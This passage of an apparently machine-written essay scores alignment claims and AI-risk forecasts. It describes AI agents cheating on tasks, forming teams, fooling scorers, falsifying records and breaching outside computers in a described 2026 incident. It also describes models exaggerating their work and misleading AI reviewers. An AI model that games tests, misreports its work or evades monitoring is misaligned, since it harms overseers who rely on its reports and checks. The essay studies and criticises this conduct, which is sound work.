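Someone can therefore be right about the general danger and still underestimate a particular case. Cotra's surprise also weakens the idea that reassurance from their own researchers made OpenAI's leaders overconfident, since a worried outsider with no such incentive had also expected something much milder.

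Sceptics also made claims that we can check. In July, Newport argued in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that the agents had only done what the test was designed to make them do, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. The later reports support the charge of sloppiness but not the rest of his argument, since the agents were never asked to form teams, fool the scorer or falsify their records. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* took the incident more seriously at the time, citing safety experts who thought it showed that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability.

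### How well aligned current models are

In April 2026, three months before the attack, Greenblatt disputed the belief that current models really try to do what they should. He wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that many people believe this, especially AI company employees. In his experience, models often exaggerated their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks they quite often cheated, usually without making this clear.

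His evidence came mostly from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he found much more misaligned than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect. One possible reason he gave is that he uses models in unusual ways, on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. He also suggested that Anthropic may have relied too much on its own measurements and on how its staff use the models, and that it may have had commercial reasons to understate problems. If his unusual use explains most of the difference, the cards were accurate about ordinary use, and readers became too confident only when they applied them to harder work.

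The Hugging Face breach fits his account well, since the agents misbehaved mainly on tasks that seemed impossible. He had expected his observations to apply to other companies' models, and OpenAI's did cheat in this way. He attributed the misbehaviour he had seen to a jumble of habits that had earned rewards in training, rather than to a consistent hidden goal.

The security company Gray Swan offers more systematic evidence. In December 2026 it began using its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to publish how often different models cheat across 25 scenarios. Each company's claims concern slightly different behaviour, so the comparison is rough.

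| Model | Share of runs with cheating | What its developer had said |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model so far |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Leike had described large improvements in earlier Claude models |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | No comparable claim discussed here |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | No comparable claim discussed here |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | No comparable claim discussed here |

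Astra's low rate is consistent with OpenAI's claim, although Gray Swan tested a later version, and a model that rarely cheats on tasks might still try to avoid monitoring. The two Google models' rates differ almost eightfold, so a company's reputation is a poor guide to how any one of its models will behave.

Even a 0.8% cheating rate is high when a company runs many agents at once. If each agent cheats independently at that rate, the chance that at least one of 500 cheats is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰⁰, or about 98%. A single agent started the message board that the attackers used. A model that never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to about 12% of similar ones, however many times Gray Swan repeated each scenario.

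### Checks that reassure without testing

In the safety engineering paper *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for checks that could not have revealed a problem but make people feel safer anyway.

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case, a document meant to show that the aircraft was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

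Safe and unsafe models are equally likely to pass a check that cannot detect any of the relevant problems, so a pass should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Most checks used in practice can detect some problems but not others. OpenAI's repair work on 5 July dealt with real security weaknesses, but it could not show whether agents were cooperating. The people in charge did not know to look for that, and the repairs made them confident enough to resume testing.

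Another problem is that some alignment benchmarks partly measure general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave chat models a range of ability tests, combined the results into one capability score for each model, and checked whether more capable models also did better on safety benchmarks. Scores on MT-Bench, which measures how good a model's answers are in conversation, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, higher than the average of 0.68 between two ability tests. A higher MT-Bench score is therefore mostly evidence that a model is more capable. A company that presents it as progress on safety may reassure people about a system that has also become more dangerous.

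This does not discredit every alignment test. Ren and colleagues studied models that are now old, and a benchmark of conversational quality is very different from an audit that tempts a model to misbehave. They also warn that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what to look for, and that misleading reports sometimes convinced them even when he had. Runs that involved cheating could look better to reviewers while achieving less. A company that uses such reviews to choose its best work might therefore select for cheating.

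Leike favours having AI agents do more and more alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Alignment research includes many tasks that people judge badly, so training would favour the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes or give arguments that people can't evaluate. Because they share training data and often the same underlying model, many of them may make the same mistake.

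Adding reviewers does little to correct mistakes they all share. Suppose a safety argument has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, all the reviewers are blind to the same 10% of flaws, and each independently misses 20% of the rest. If five reviewers approve the argument, the chance that it is flawed should fall to about 2.4%, and a thousand more approvals would barely lower it further. A company that assumed each of the five independently misses 20% of all flaws would put the chance at about 0.008%, roughly 300 times too low.

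Human researchers share blind spots too, and Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than a measurement. They think automation could still work, and they want developers to train agents to do these hard-to-judge tasks reliably, either by getting good habits to carry over from easier tasks or by using AI to help people supervise. Until someone shows that either method works, many AI-written safety results should raise confidence much less than the same number of independent human results.

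### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts that give a probability, a date and a clear outcome are easier to check than safety assessments. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Suppose someone lists ten possible AI incidents for a given year, and three of them occur. A forecaster who gave each a 5% chance scores (3 × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05²)/10 = 0.2725. One who gave each a 30% chance scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.21.

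| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5% for every incident | 0.2725 |
| 30% for every incident | 0.21 |
| 50% for every incident | 0.25 |
| 95% for every incident | 0.6325 |
| 60% for the three that occurred and 10% for the others | 0.055 |

The reassuring forecaster scores worse than one who says 50% every time, and the constantly alarmed forecaster scores much worse than either. The forecaster who could tell which incidents were likely scores best.

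If a forecaster gives every incident the same probability *f*, and a share *b* of the incidents occur, the score is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*f* − *b*)². The second term is the square of the forecaster's average error. The 5% forecaster was 25 percentage points too low, which added 0.0625 to the score. If the warranted risk was 30%, those 25 points are the confidence gap.

Ten incidents are a small sample, but if each had an independent 5% chance of occurring, three or more would occur by luck only about 1% of the time. Real incidents are not fully independent, however. OpenAI's and Anthropic's both involved capable agents in security tests during the same summer, so they are weaker evidence than two unrelated surprises would be.

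### Forecasts of AI progress and risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions with known answers.

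Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. If we treat all four as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score (lower is better) is about 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

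Superforecasters and experts both overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they did not underestimate all new technology. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

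More recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with about 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. People who expect AI to improve slowly will probably also expect less danger in the next few years, so they can have false confidence that neither kind of alignment research caused.

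In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions, such as those about the next year's benchmarks, had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including human extinction. The most accurate forecasters did not agree on an extinction estimate that others could adopt. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

The institute then tried to find out what evidence would bring the two sides together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify the source of their disagreement. The participants were eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Even after long discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, compared with 0.12% for the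 sceptics.

The most useful question the two sides found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Both sides said the answer would affect their estimates, but it would probably close only a small part of the gap between them. Much of their disagreement was about longer-term questions, such as how quickly AI would transform the world. Their views were much closer when they considered the next thousand years.

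Carlsmith's rule helps explain why no single finding is likely to bring the sceptics and the worried group to agree. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% can expect at most a 0.6% chance of ever seeing evidence strong enough to raise it to 20%, the worried group's estimate, because 0.6% × 20% = 0.12%. But a worried participant can rationally expect up to an 80% chance of coming down to the sceptics' figure.

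The Hugging Face breach only partly met the institute's test. The agents gained access to other companies' computers, but the attack faded as OpenAI's test runs ended, and the investigators did not report that agents had kept themselves running against OpenAI's wishes. Rosenberg and colleagues could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people for new estimates. If the sceptics have not changed theirs, either the breach did not surprise them or they are not updating as they said they would.

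### The record of fundamental researchers

Fundamental researchers have mostly made predictions about AI itself, and some events of 2026 support those predictions. In their September 2026 review of the year since their book came out, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed agents that could automate hours of programming, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, and the swarms at OpenAI. They also noted that the swarms turned out to be much worse than the first announcements had suggested.

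These events fit MIRI's long-standing warning that capable AI would pursue goals nobody wanted. But Greenblatt and METR, who study current models, had given similar warnings earlier in the year. Suppose the theorists had put the chance of a breach like this by the end of 2026 at 90%, and worried prosaic researchers had put it at 60%. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now favour the theorists by only 60 to 40. If optimists had put the chance at 5%, the same reasoning would favour the theorists over the optimists by about 95 to 5. The breach is therefore much stronger evidence against the optimists than for either worried group over the other. These figures are illustrative, because none of these groups published a probability for this event.

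Critics often fault theorists for this lack of figures. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces an essay by people who build AI and accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making a case that nothing could disprove. Randall quotes Yudkowsky as saying that naming particular years harms clear thinking, and that he has avoided turning his intuitions about timing into probabilities. He fears that stating a number would distort his judgement. Withholding probabilities may help his thinking, but it prevents others from calculating his Brier score.

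Other predictions are hard to score because of their wording. In August 2025, Bensinger and colleagues wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. The first statement could come from someone who put the chance at 5% or at 40%. Both statements can therefore look reasonable whatever happens by 2027.

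MIRI's pessimism about alignment is no easier to check. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recalls an April 2022 post in which a MIRI co-founder said it was obvious that humanity would not solve the problem or even try very hard. Since then, many more people have worked on alignment and several companies have slowed down, at least briefly, but nobody said in advance how much effort would count as trying hard.

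Soares has since given something closer to a forecast. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. This forecast has a date, but if he is right, nobody will be alive to score it. If he is wrong, his Brier score will be at least 0.25, but one bad score would not show that his estimate was unreasonable. People who forecast extinction therefore also need to forecast earlier events that people would survive and could count.

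Some of the most worried forecasters have checked their own predictions against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, an estimate they later raised to around 75%, and that most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. They had overestimated the speed of AI progress, while the superforecasters had underestimated it, and the size of both errors can be checked.

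### Promises without dates

Research promises are even harder to score than predictions about AI. A group looking for a theory of safe intelligence decides for itself when to admit failure, as MIRI did in 2020. Bengio did not attach a probability or a date to his new optimism.

Prosaic researchers have made such promises too. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027. But it did not say what result would count as a solution, and it closed the team long before the deadline.

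A forecast with a date is still hard to check if its outcome is vague or hard to observe. In a revised version of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that within six months frontier agents would probably be capable of running a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. One reader had taken the original post to predict a complete AI takeover in that time, and another explained the difference. The revised forecast has a deadline of the end of February 2027, but it concerns what agents could do. If nobody has found a hidden operation by then, agents may have been incapable of one, may not have tried, or may have hidden it well.

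Greenblatt's April forecasts are more useful. He gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, the misbehaviour he described would become much rarer on comparable work, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would disappear almost completely. The first forecast will get a Brier score of 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. He could name a set of tasks and ask someone else to judge the results, to prevent arguments in April 2027.

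Fundamental researchers could do the same with milestones. For example, a research group might promise to publish a proof by the end of 2027 that holds under conditions experts agree are realistic, and to let an outside team check it by mid-2028. A working system would have to meet a stated standard by a later date. The researchers and their funders would each write down in advance how likely they think each step is.

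Suppose a funder thinks a moonshot has a 10% chance of succeeding within ten years. The project has an 80% chance of reaching its first milestone by year three if it will eventually succeed, and a 20% chance if it will fail. If the project misses the milestone, the funder's estimate should fall to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%. If it reaches the milestone, the estimate should rise to about 31%. Without a milestone, the funder might keep the 10% estimate and put off more urgent work until year ten.

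Easy milestones would make this exercise nearly worthless. If a project that will succeed has a 95% chance of publishing a paper by year three, and one that will fail has a 90% chance, publication should raise the funder's estimate only from 10% to 10.5%. Researchers may still prefer easy milestones because they could lose their grant if they miss a harder one. Funders could reduce that temptation by continuing to pay people who miss a milestone but honestly predicted the miss. *Consider chilling out in 2028* includes a critic's plea for the AI safety community to make its predictions testable sooner, because waiting a decade to discover a mistake could waste a great deal of talent.

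Outsiders also need a reliable record of what happened. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told senators that policymakers need factual information about how AI systems have behaved. If companies keep some serious incidents secret, a forecast that gave a 5% chance of one would look more accurate than it was.
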